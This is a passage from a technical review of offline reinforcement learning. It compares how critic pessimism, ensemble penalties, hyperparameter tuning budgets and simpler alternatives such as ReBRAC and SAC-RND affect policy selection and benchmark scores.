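The critics overestimated the return on every task, most of all for D4PG. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to produce the best policy but actually produced the worst.

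Paine and colleagues then used fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which trains a new critic for each finished policy on the same data. Because the policy is fixed, training can't pull it toward the new critic's errors. The rank correlation between the new values and the true returns was above 0.9 on most tasks for imitation and CRR, but remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. Choosing policies by the critic's average target error worked poorly, since a critic can match its own targets even when its policy is poor.

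CRR's values were too high but still ranked its policies well, which suggests that keeping the policy near the data matters more for selection than keeping the values low. None of the three algorithms used a disagreement penalty, so the study doesn't show how well SAC-N's or EDAC's values would rank policies.

Values that are too low can also be useful for choosing between policies. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trains policies to decide how long buses should wait at stops. Its critics underestimated the return, but their values had a rank correlation of 0.67 with it. The policies split clearly into a good group and a bad group, so the correlation may mostly reflect that split and be of little use for picking the best of the good policies.

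Comparing policies trained with different penalties is harder, because weakening the penalty can raise the predicted value without improving the policy. In Kidambi and colleagues' results for MOReL on Hopper, the pessimistic returns put the policies from the four strictest thresholds in the right order, but adding the loosest threshold and the version with no detector cuts the rank correlation to 0.26. The version with no detector had the highest predicted return, so choosing by predicted return would give a true return 22% below the best available. Choosing SAC-N's number of critics or MSG's β by the critic's own value would presumably carry the same risk.

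FQE reduces this problem, but the developer must also choose FQE's own settings. In *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Jiang (2021) call this a chicken-and-egg situation. Their alternative has no such settings. It worked on Atari games but did worse with continuous actions because the critics were poor, so they combined it with off-policy evaluation methods such as FQE. According to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), most offline RL papers avoid the question and report results for the best settings.

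An ensemble of dynamics models can also estimate a policy's return. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) run the policy in the models and take the median return. They choose the models' settings so that the ensemble's variance roughly matches its squared error on the data, since a much larger squared error would mean that the models agree on wrong predictions. The estimates' average absolute error was less than a quarter of FQE's. However, the tests used datasets collected to cover a wide range of behaviour, and comparing variance with error on the data can't detect errors that the models share outside it. For policies trained with other algorithms, such as MOPO, Fellows and colleagues don't expect the estimate to match the return and use it only for ranking.

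The policy or action with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated, whichever estimator is used. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* therefore keeps the critic that selects treatments separate from every model that later evaluates the outcomes.

### Steep slopes from unlimited pessimism

Pessimism can also damage the slope of the critic's value with respect to the action. CQL, for example, sets no limit on how far it can push a value down, while a variant called Cal-QL stops once the value reaches that of a reference policy. In *RankQ*, Choi and Xu (2026) tracked this slope while a robot arm learned to stack cubes. During offline training, CQL had the largest spikes in slope, and Cal-QL had smaller ones. The spikes shrank as offline training continued. Choi and Xu suggest that switching to online training near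 a peak could destabilize the policy, though they didn't test this directly.

The slopes can also point toward actions that fail. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, success required an action inside a circle, and the data included failed actions to the right of it. For many starting actions, following the slope of CQL's or Cal-QL's critic led to a recorded failure, because both methods favour recorded actions whether or not they succeeded.

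RankQ trains the critic to rank successful actions highest, followed by slightly perturbed copies, more strongly perturbed copies, and random actions. On the cube task, CQL and Cal-QL ranked successful actions above random and strongly perturbed ones about as reliably as RankQ did. They were less reliable at ranking successful actions above slightly perturbed ones, although they came close to RankQ later in training. Training changes an actor's actions in small steps, so the actor depends on these comparisons between similar actions.

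After online training, RankQ succeeded in 88.0% of simulated attempts, Cal-QL in 74.3% and CQL in 69.0%. But ranking actions better didn't always produce a better policy right after offline training. On a pen-twirling task, RankQ succeeded in 5% of attempts at that stage and Cal-QL in 75%, though both reached at least 96% after online training.

This evidence concerns CQL and Cal-QL, which don't penalize disagreement. EDAC might have a similar problem, since its diversity term can make the critics' minimum fall steeply in every direction from a recorded action. Choi and Xu's experiments don't show whether EDAC has this problem.

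### Correcting the scale afterwards

If a critic's only fault is the level of its values, it may be possible to correct them after training. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call a value estimate $v$ calibrated if

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R + \gamma v(S') \mid v(S)\right].$$

When a critic predicts the same value for a group of states, such as 50, their average target should also be 50. One method groups states by predicted value, replaces each group's prediction with its average target, recomputes the targets and repeats, keeping the policy and the original critic fixed. Another version fits a curve that never decreases, so it can't reverse the order of two predictions.

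They prove that the remaining error is limited by two quantities:

$$\|v - V^\pi\| \le \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\left(\text{calibration error} + \min_g \|g(v) - V^\pi\|\right).$$

The constant $C$ grows as the policy's states drift away from the data. The second term in the brackets is the error that remains after the best possible correction $g$ of the predicted values. If the critic assigns 7 to two states, one worth 10 and the other worth 4, any correction based only on the predicted value gives both states the same corrected value. The same approach applies to actions, but an increasing correction can't fix the earlier choice between A and B, because it keeps B's 8 above A's 7.

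In a test of eleven policies on Hopper's medium data, recalibrating a frozen, reasonably well-trained FQE critic reduced its calibration error to about 78% of its original size. The error in the policies' estimated returns fell only to 97.8%, and the squared error against the targets didn't improve. van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend recalibration to the weights that make recorded data represent a new policy, again correcting the scale while preserving the order.

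Recalibration is better suited to reporting a policy's value than to training the policy, because raising a penalized critic's values to the right level would also remove the safety margin that the penalty added.

### The defence that a bound only has to prevent bad choices

A defender of penalties can reply that a lower bound doesn't need to track the return. If no action's penalized value exceeds its true value, picking the action with the highest penalized value loses at most the gap between the best action's true and penalized values, by the same reasoning as in MOPO's guarantee. With penalties of 3 on A and 1 on B, the loss is at most 3 and is actually 1. A penalty of 50 on a bad action does no harm. This would explain how EDAC could have low, poorly ordered values and still come first in the locomotion rerun by Tarasov and colleagues.

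The argument is sound, but it requires the bound to hold for the action the policy picks, and maximization favours actions whose values are overestimated. EDAC's values are low on average, but that doesn't show that the bound holds for the chosen action. If the estimates for nine actions are 10 too low and the estimate for a tenth is 20 too high, the average is 7 too low, yet training pushes the actor towards the tenth. The gap between the bound and the true return also has to be small for at least one good action, or the bound is too loose to be useful. Even if the policy avoids disasters, its critic can slow later online training or mislead a developer choosing between policies.

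The checkpoint experiment that compares critic spread with error could also test this defence if the researcher looks for better actions in each state and measures their gaps. The results would support the defence if overestimates of chosen actions stayed rare and small late in training and some nearly optimal action always had a small gap. The defence would fail if the penalized value kept rising while the true return fell.

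The slope of the penalized value with respect to the action needs a separate test. Hopper has three motors, so estimating the true slope at a state takes six runs, two per motor, with the torque slightly raised or lowered. The changes should be about as large as the actor's usual steps, because contact with the ground can make the effects of tiny changes erratic. The critic can guide the actor well even if its values are far below the true returns, as long as the penalized slope mostly points toward higher true returns. But if the slope mostly points back toward the recorded action when a better one lies further out, the penalty is holding the policy back, even if every bound is valid.

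## Do the gains survive equal tuning and simpler alternatives?

The researchers who published scores for SAC-N, EDAC, MOPO and MSG tuned the strength of the penalty separately for different datasets. A high score could mean that the penalty falls on the right actions, or that its strength suits the dataset, in which case a cruder penalty of similar strength might do as well. Giving every method the same tuning budget helps to separate these explanations, as does replacing the ensemble with something that doesn't measure disagreement.

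### What each method tuned

| Method | Settings chosen per dataset | Values |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-N | Number of critics | 10 to 500 |
| EDAC | Number of critics | 10 or 50 |
| | Diversity weight η | 0 to 5 for locomotion, 10 to 1,000 for the hand |
| MOPO | Penalty weight λ and rollout length | Mostly 1 or 5 for each |
| MSG | Penalty weight β | 4 or 8 in the main experiments |
| | Regularizer weight α | Several values, including 0 |

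The MOPO and MSG papers explicitly report the score of the best combination of settings, judged by returns in the simulator. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many offline papers tune this way and rarely make clear how many test runs they used. This undermines the offline premise, because researchers study learning from fixed data for situations where trial runs are expensive or dangerous, and a developer who can run hundreds of them isn't in such a situation.

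The test episodes used for tuning can contain almost as many steps as the dataset. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the method ReBRAC, compared 20 combinations of two penalty weights on each locomotion dataset, with four training runs per combination and ten test episodes per run. Those 800 episodes contain up to 800,000 steps, compared with a million in a medium dataset.

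The best of many measured scores is also inflated, for the same reason that an actor finds overrated actions. If ten settings are equally good and each measured score has an error with a standard deviation of 5, the highest score will be about 7.7 points too high on average. Retraining the chosen setting with new random seeds, as the ReBRAC paper did, removes this inflation, but the developer has still used the environment to choose the setting.

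### Equal budgets for every method

Jackson and colleagues define an offline method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each setting, the same for all datasets. Their protocol then simulates a developer with a limited number of test episodes:

1. Draw settings at random from the method's range and train a policy with each. In their experiments, this gave 20 policies per method and dataset.
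2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the scores.
3. Pick eight of the policies at random and let a bandit algorithm test them. Each test reveals the score of a single episode.
4. After each test, take the policy with the best estimate so far and record its true average score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 500 simulated developers and average the results.

The bandit algorithm favours policies with a high average score so far and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tested. This produces a curve of score against number of test episodes. Most published scores correspond to the far end, where testing is unlimited.

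More testing can temporarily lead to a worse choice of policy. On Hopper's medium data, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average score than the best ones but a higher maximum. For example, if one policy always scores 100 and three others score 105 in half their episodes and 60 in the rest, choosing at random gives an average of 86.9. If each policy is tested for one episode and the highest scorer is chosen, the average falls to 84.7, because at least one of the three inconsistent policies scores 105 seven times out of eight. Evaluations that assume a policy's true average is known after one test miss this effect.

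Jackson and colleagues tested ten algorithms on nine datasets: three for locomotion, three for pen twirling, and one each for a robot in a kitchen, a flat maze and an ant maze. No algorithm did well on all of them. ReBRAC and implicit Q-learning (IQL), neither of which uses a large ensemble, were the strongest overall. ReBRAC was the best method at some budget on five datasets, and IQL on four. On the six datasets outside locomotion, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth at any budget and failed to beat plain imitation. COMBO doesn't estimate uncertainty, so its failure suggests that other features of these model-based methods are part of the problem.

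The fixed ranges can disadvantage ensembles. SAC-N's range was 5 to 200 critics, which excludes the 500 that An and colleagues used on Hopper's medium data, one of the nine test datasets. EDAC's diversity weight ranged from 0 to 1,000. If the draws were uniform, only one in 200 would fall between 0 and 5, where An and colleagues had found good settings for locomotion. A poor result for EDAC under this protocol may therefore reflect how badly its settings transfer between tasks. That matters to a developer, but it is weak evidence about whether disagreement among EDAC's critics identifies errors in their value estimates.

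Jackson and colleagues also built two methods from existing parts. TD3-AWR is ReBRAC with a different imitation term, which copies a recorded action more strongly when the critic rates it above average. It scored higher than ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets and lower on one, despite having more settings to tune. MoBRAC trains a policy with ReBRAC on rollouts from MOPO's dynamics models. It beat the other model-based methods on six datasets and tied with MOPO on three. MoBRAC changed how the policy learns, so its gains didn't require a better estimate of model error. However, Jackson and colleagues chose the parts after seeing which baselines did best on the same nine datasets, which favours the new methods.

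### How far new settings took MOPO

Lu and colleagues compared six penalties with the true model error and also measured how much MOPO improves when its settings change. The table gives average scores on 12 locomotion datasets.

| Version | Average score | Gain over MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO, tuned per dataset within its original range | 34.2 | |
| One new setting for all datasets | 49.0 | 43% |
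| The better of two new settings on each dataset | 57.8 | 69% |
| Automated search on each dataset | 65.2 | 91% |

The shared setting used ten models and rollouts of 20 steps, where MOPO had used at most five steps. It also replaced MOPO's penalty with the ensemble standard deviation and adjusted its weight during training to satisfy a fixed constraint. Because the kind of penalty changed too, the 43% gain doesn't come from retuning alone. It is still a strong result, because one setting for all datasets beat a version tuned for each one.

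About half of the 31-point total gain came from the shared setting, and the other half came from choosing settings for each dataset based on the returns they produced. The automated search took about 200 hours per dataset on one graphics card, and the best settings varied widely. Even among the six datasets for which the search chose the ensemble standard deviation, the penalty weight ranged from 0.99 to 37.

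Hopper's medium-expert data give the clearest evidence that the amount of caution matters. On this dataset, the search kept MOPO's own penalty but raised its weight to 39, the rollout length to 43 steps and the number of models to 12. The score rose from 24.9 to 105.8. A better kind of uncertainty measure can't explain most of that improvement. Some of it may come from the longer rollouts rather than the penalty, because they make the policy depend less on the critic's estimate at the end of each rollout.

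### Substitutes for a large ensemble

Three later methods reach scores similar to EDAC's with fewer critics. The table gives published averages over 18 locomotion, six ant-maze and 12 robotic-hand datasets. Scores in brackets come from the reruns in the ReBRAC paper.

| Method | Critics | Source of caution | Locomotion | Ant mazes | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 10 to 50 | Spread, with a diversity term | 85.2 | 0 | 21.9 |
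| LB-SAC | 2 to 50 | Spread, with large batches | 86.4 | not tested | not tested |
| SAC-RND | 2 | Novelty of the state and action | 85.2 (82.6) | 76.6 (60.9) | 12.9 |
| ReBRAC | 2 | Distance from the recorded action | 81.2 | 76.8 | 58.6 |

#### Larger batches

LB-SAC, from Nikulin and colleagues, is SAC-N trained with large batches and a higher learning rate. With these changes, it needs many fewer critics than SAC-N and does not need EDAC's diversity term. It needed two to eight critics on HalfCheetah, four to 30 on Walker2d and 20 to 50 on Hopper. LB-SAC reached its published scores in 50 minutes on average, compared with 184 minutes for EDAC. Raising the learning rate without also raising the batch size made training stall.

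LB-SAC's success shows that adding critics is only one way to get a strong enough penalty. On HalfCheetah's random data, it scored 31.1 with two critics, slightly above EDAC's 28.4 with ten. LB-SAC still takes the minimum over its critics, so this isn't evidence against penalizing disagreement.

LB-SAC failed on Hopper's medium data with 50 critics, but adding layer normalization gave a score of 100.7 with only 25. Nikulin and colleagues attribute this to a stronger penalty on unfamiliar actions. The same change lowered the score on HalfCheetah's medium data by almost ten points because the policy became too cautious. For each dataset, they chose both the number of critics and whether to use normalization.

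#### A penalty on novelty

SAC-RND, from *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removes the large ensemble. It starts with a network $\bar f$ that has random weights and never trains. Before policy training begins, a second network $f$ learns to reproduce the outputs of $\bar f$ on the recorded states and actions. The penalty is the remaining error,

$$b(s,a) = \|f(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\|^2,$$

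which should be small for familiar actions and large for unfamiliar ones. SAC-RND subtracts a multiple of $b$ from both the critic's target and the actor's objective.

The penalty is fixed before the critics start learning and doesn't depend on the rewards, so it can't respond to particular errors that the critics develop. Yet SAC-RND matched EDAC's locomotion average exactly. This is strong evidence that a high D4RL locomotion score doesn't require disagreement among many critics. Although $b$ also estimates uncertainty due to limited data, that uncertainty is about an arbitrary random function, so $b$ is much closer to a measure of novelty than of errors in value.

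A penalty can detect unfamiliar actions well and still fail to guide a policy, as happened with the first version of SAC-RND. On Walker2d's medium data, its penalty separated recorded actions from altered ones about as well as a 25-critic ensemble, but the trained policies scored below conservative Q-learning. To find the cause, the researchers removed the critic and trained an actor using only the penalty and SAC's entropy bonus. The actor should have moved toward the recorded actions, but sometimes it moved further away. In a toy problem, the penalty's gradient was noisy and pointed toward the data only from nearby. Changing how the state enters the random network made the gradient smooth, and the actor could then follow it.

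SAC-RND depends heavily on tuning. Its best penalty weight ranged from 0.1 to 25 across the locomotion datasets, with 11 values tried on each. The SAC-RND paper estimates that a developer needs to test at least five policies online to get satisfactory results. SAC-N's range looks modest by comparison, since going from 10 to 500 critics only about doubles the number of standard deviations it subtracts from the mean estimate. The spread of the critics' estimates may therefore adjust to each dataset's scale better than a novelty score like SAC-RND's does.

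The scores in brackets are averages over ten new training runs and are lower than the original scores. The ant-maze reruns also used a newer version of the datasets, so the two ant-maze scores aren't directly comparable. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) presents a successor to SAC-RND that uses several fixed random networks. It had a higher average score than SAC-RND and varied less between runs. It also trains only two critics.

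#### Distance from the recorded action

ReBRAC doesn't estimate uncertainty beyond taking the minimum over two critics. Its actor maximizes

$$Q(s,\pi(s)) - \beta_1\|\pi(s)-a\|^2,$$

where $a$ is the recorded action, and its critic's target includes a similar penalty with weight $\beta_2$. The penalty for a given distance is the same whether the dataset contains one similar example or a thousand. ReBRAC also uses layer normalization and an extra hidden layer, with larger batches for locomotion and a higher discount factor in the ant mazes.

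On the locomotion data, ReBRAC scored four points lower than EDAC. The gap was largest on the medium-replay datasets, where EDAC averaged 83.1 and ReBRAC 75.5. These datasets mix good and bad actions, so staying close to the recorded actions is a poor rule, which is consistent with An and colleagues' argument for ensembles. But the two methods were almost level on the full-replay data, which are also varied. ReBRAC was far better on the robotic-hand tasks. In the ant mazes, it scored 76.8, close to the 80.5 from a rerun of MSG with 64 critics.

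The ablations, each averaged over four training runs, show which parts of ReBRAC matter.

| Version | Locomotion | Ant mazes | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 |
| No penalty in the critic's target | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 |
| No layer normalization | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 |
| No penalty in the actor's objective | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Removing layer normalization or the actor's penalty severely reduced ReBRAC's performance, while removing the critic's penalty hardly mattered. ReBRAC's predecessor, TD3+BC, scored 71.4 on locomotion with only layer normalization added, so normalization isn't sufficient alone. ReBRAC's success suggests that a policy needs to stay near the data and that its critic needs protection against runaway values. A large ensemble may provide some of both. Layer normalization reduced the number of critics that LB-SAC needed on Hopper, which is consistent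 with this. But the original EDAC and MSG didn't use layer normalization, so comparing their scores with ReBRAC's doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

ReBRAC's scores also depend on tuning. With one randomly chosen combination of penalty weights, its expected locomotion score was 62.0, rising to 74.8 for the best of five and 76.0 for the best of 20. Tuning therefore added 14 points, more than three times EDAC's lead. When only one policy could be tested, IQL scored higher than ReBRAC, at 65.0.

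### Where the methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Jackson and colleagues made the most recent direct comparison, using their own reimplementations and five training runs for each dataset. The table shows their average locomotion scores for each type of data.

| Data | Imitation | IQL | MOPO | MOReL | SAC-N | EDAC | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (3 datasets) | 2.7 | 8.1 | 22.1 | 18.0 | 24.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
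| Medium, medium-replay and medium-expert (9) | 52.1 | 78.9 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 86.5 | 88.6 | 88.0 |
| Expert (3) | 103.7 | 104.8 | 40.1 | 24.3 | 65.3 | 28.7 | 109.0 |

EDAC and ReBRAC were level on the nine datasets between random and expert quality. The random data favour ensembles, since SAC-N led there and imitating the recorded behaviour is useless. The expert results count against ensembles. EDAC scored 2.3 on HalfCheetah and 4.9 on Hopper, although An and colleagues had reported more than 100 on both, and SAC-N scored 3.2 on Walker2d. Nikulin and colleagues had updated the target critics ten times more slowly for the Walker2d expert dataset alone, so success there may depend on a setting unrelated to uncertainty.

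In Upadhyay's 2026 comparison, which reuses older scores, ReBRAC scores 89.7, between EDAC and SAC-N. Upadhyay also ran an ablation on four datasets, varying the weight of the penalty that subtracts the spread from the critic's targets. The average score was 57.7 with no penalty and 59.4 with the weight chosen for each dataset. With a single training run per dataset, that difference is too small to show that the subtraction helps.

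PhyB, also from 2026, averaged 91.0 on locomotion using the same settings for every dataset, so high scores don't always require tuning the pessimism for each dataset. The shared settings could still have been tuned on this benchmark, however.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair comparison would give every method the same networks, normalization, batch size, number of updates, discount factor and reward scale. Researchers would choose each method's range of settings on one group of tasks and test it on another, allowing every method the same number of online trial episodes. They would report scores for several numbers of trial episodes, including none, and take the final scores from new training runs.

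Equal tuning still wouldn't show whether the spread penalizes the right actions, because one penalty may be easier to tune. To test this, researchers could compare SAC-N's spread penalty with one based on distance to the nearest recorded state-action pair, using the same set of penalty values for both. They would rank a batch of candidate actions by distance, then assign the largest spread value to the most distant action, the second largest to the next, and so on. The two penalties would then have the same average and extremes, and would differ only in which actions they discourage most. Lu and colleagues found that returns also depend on the relative sizes of the penalties, so matching the averages alone wouldn't be enough.

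If SAC-N's ensemble spread still produced better policies than a distance-based penalty with the same values, its advantage would come from which actions it penalizes most. If the two did equally well across random, mixed and expert data, the ensemble would mainly be helping by setting a suitable overall penalty size. A third version could assign the same penalty values to actions at random. If it matched the other two, the choice of which actions to penalize would hardly matter on these tasks.
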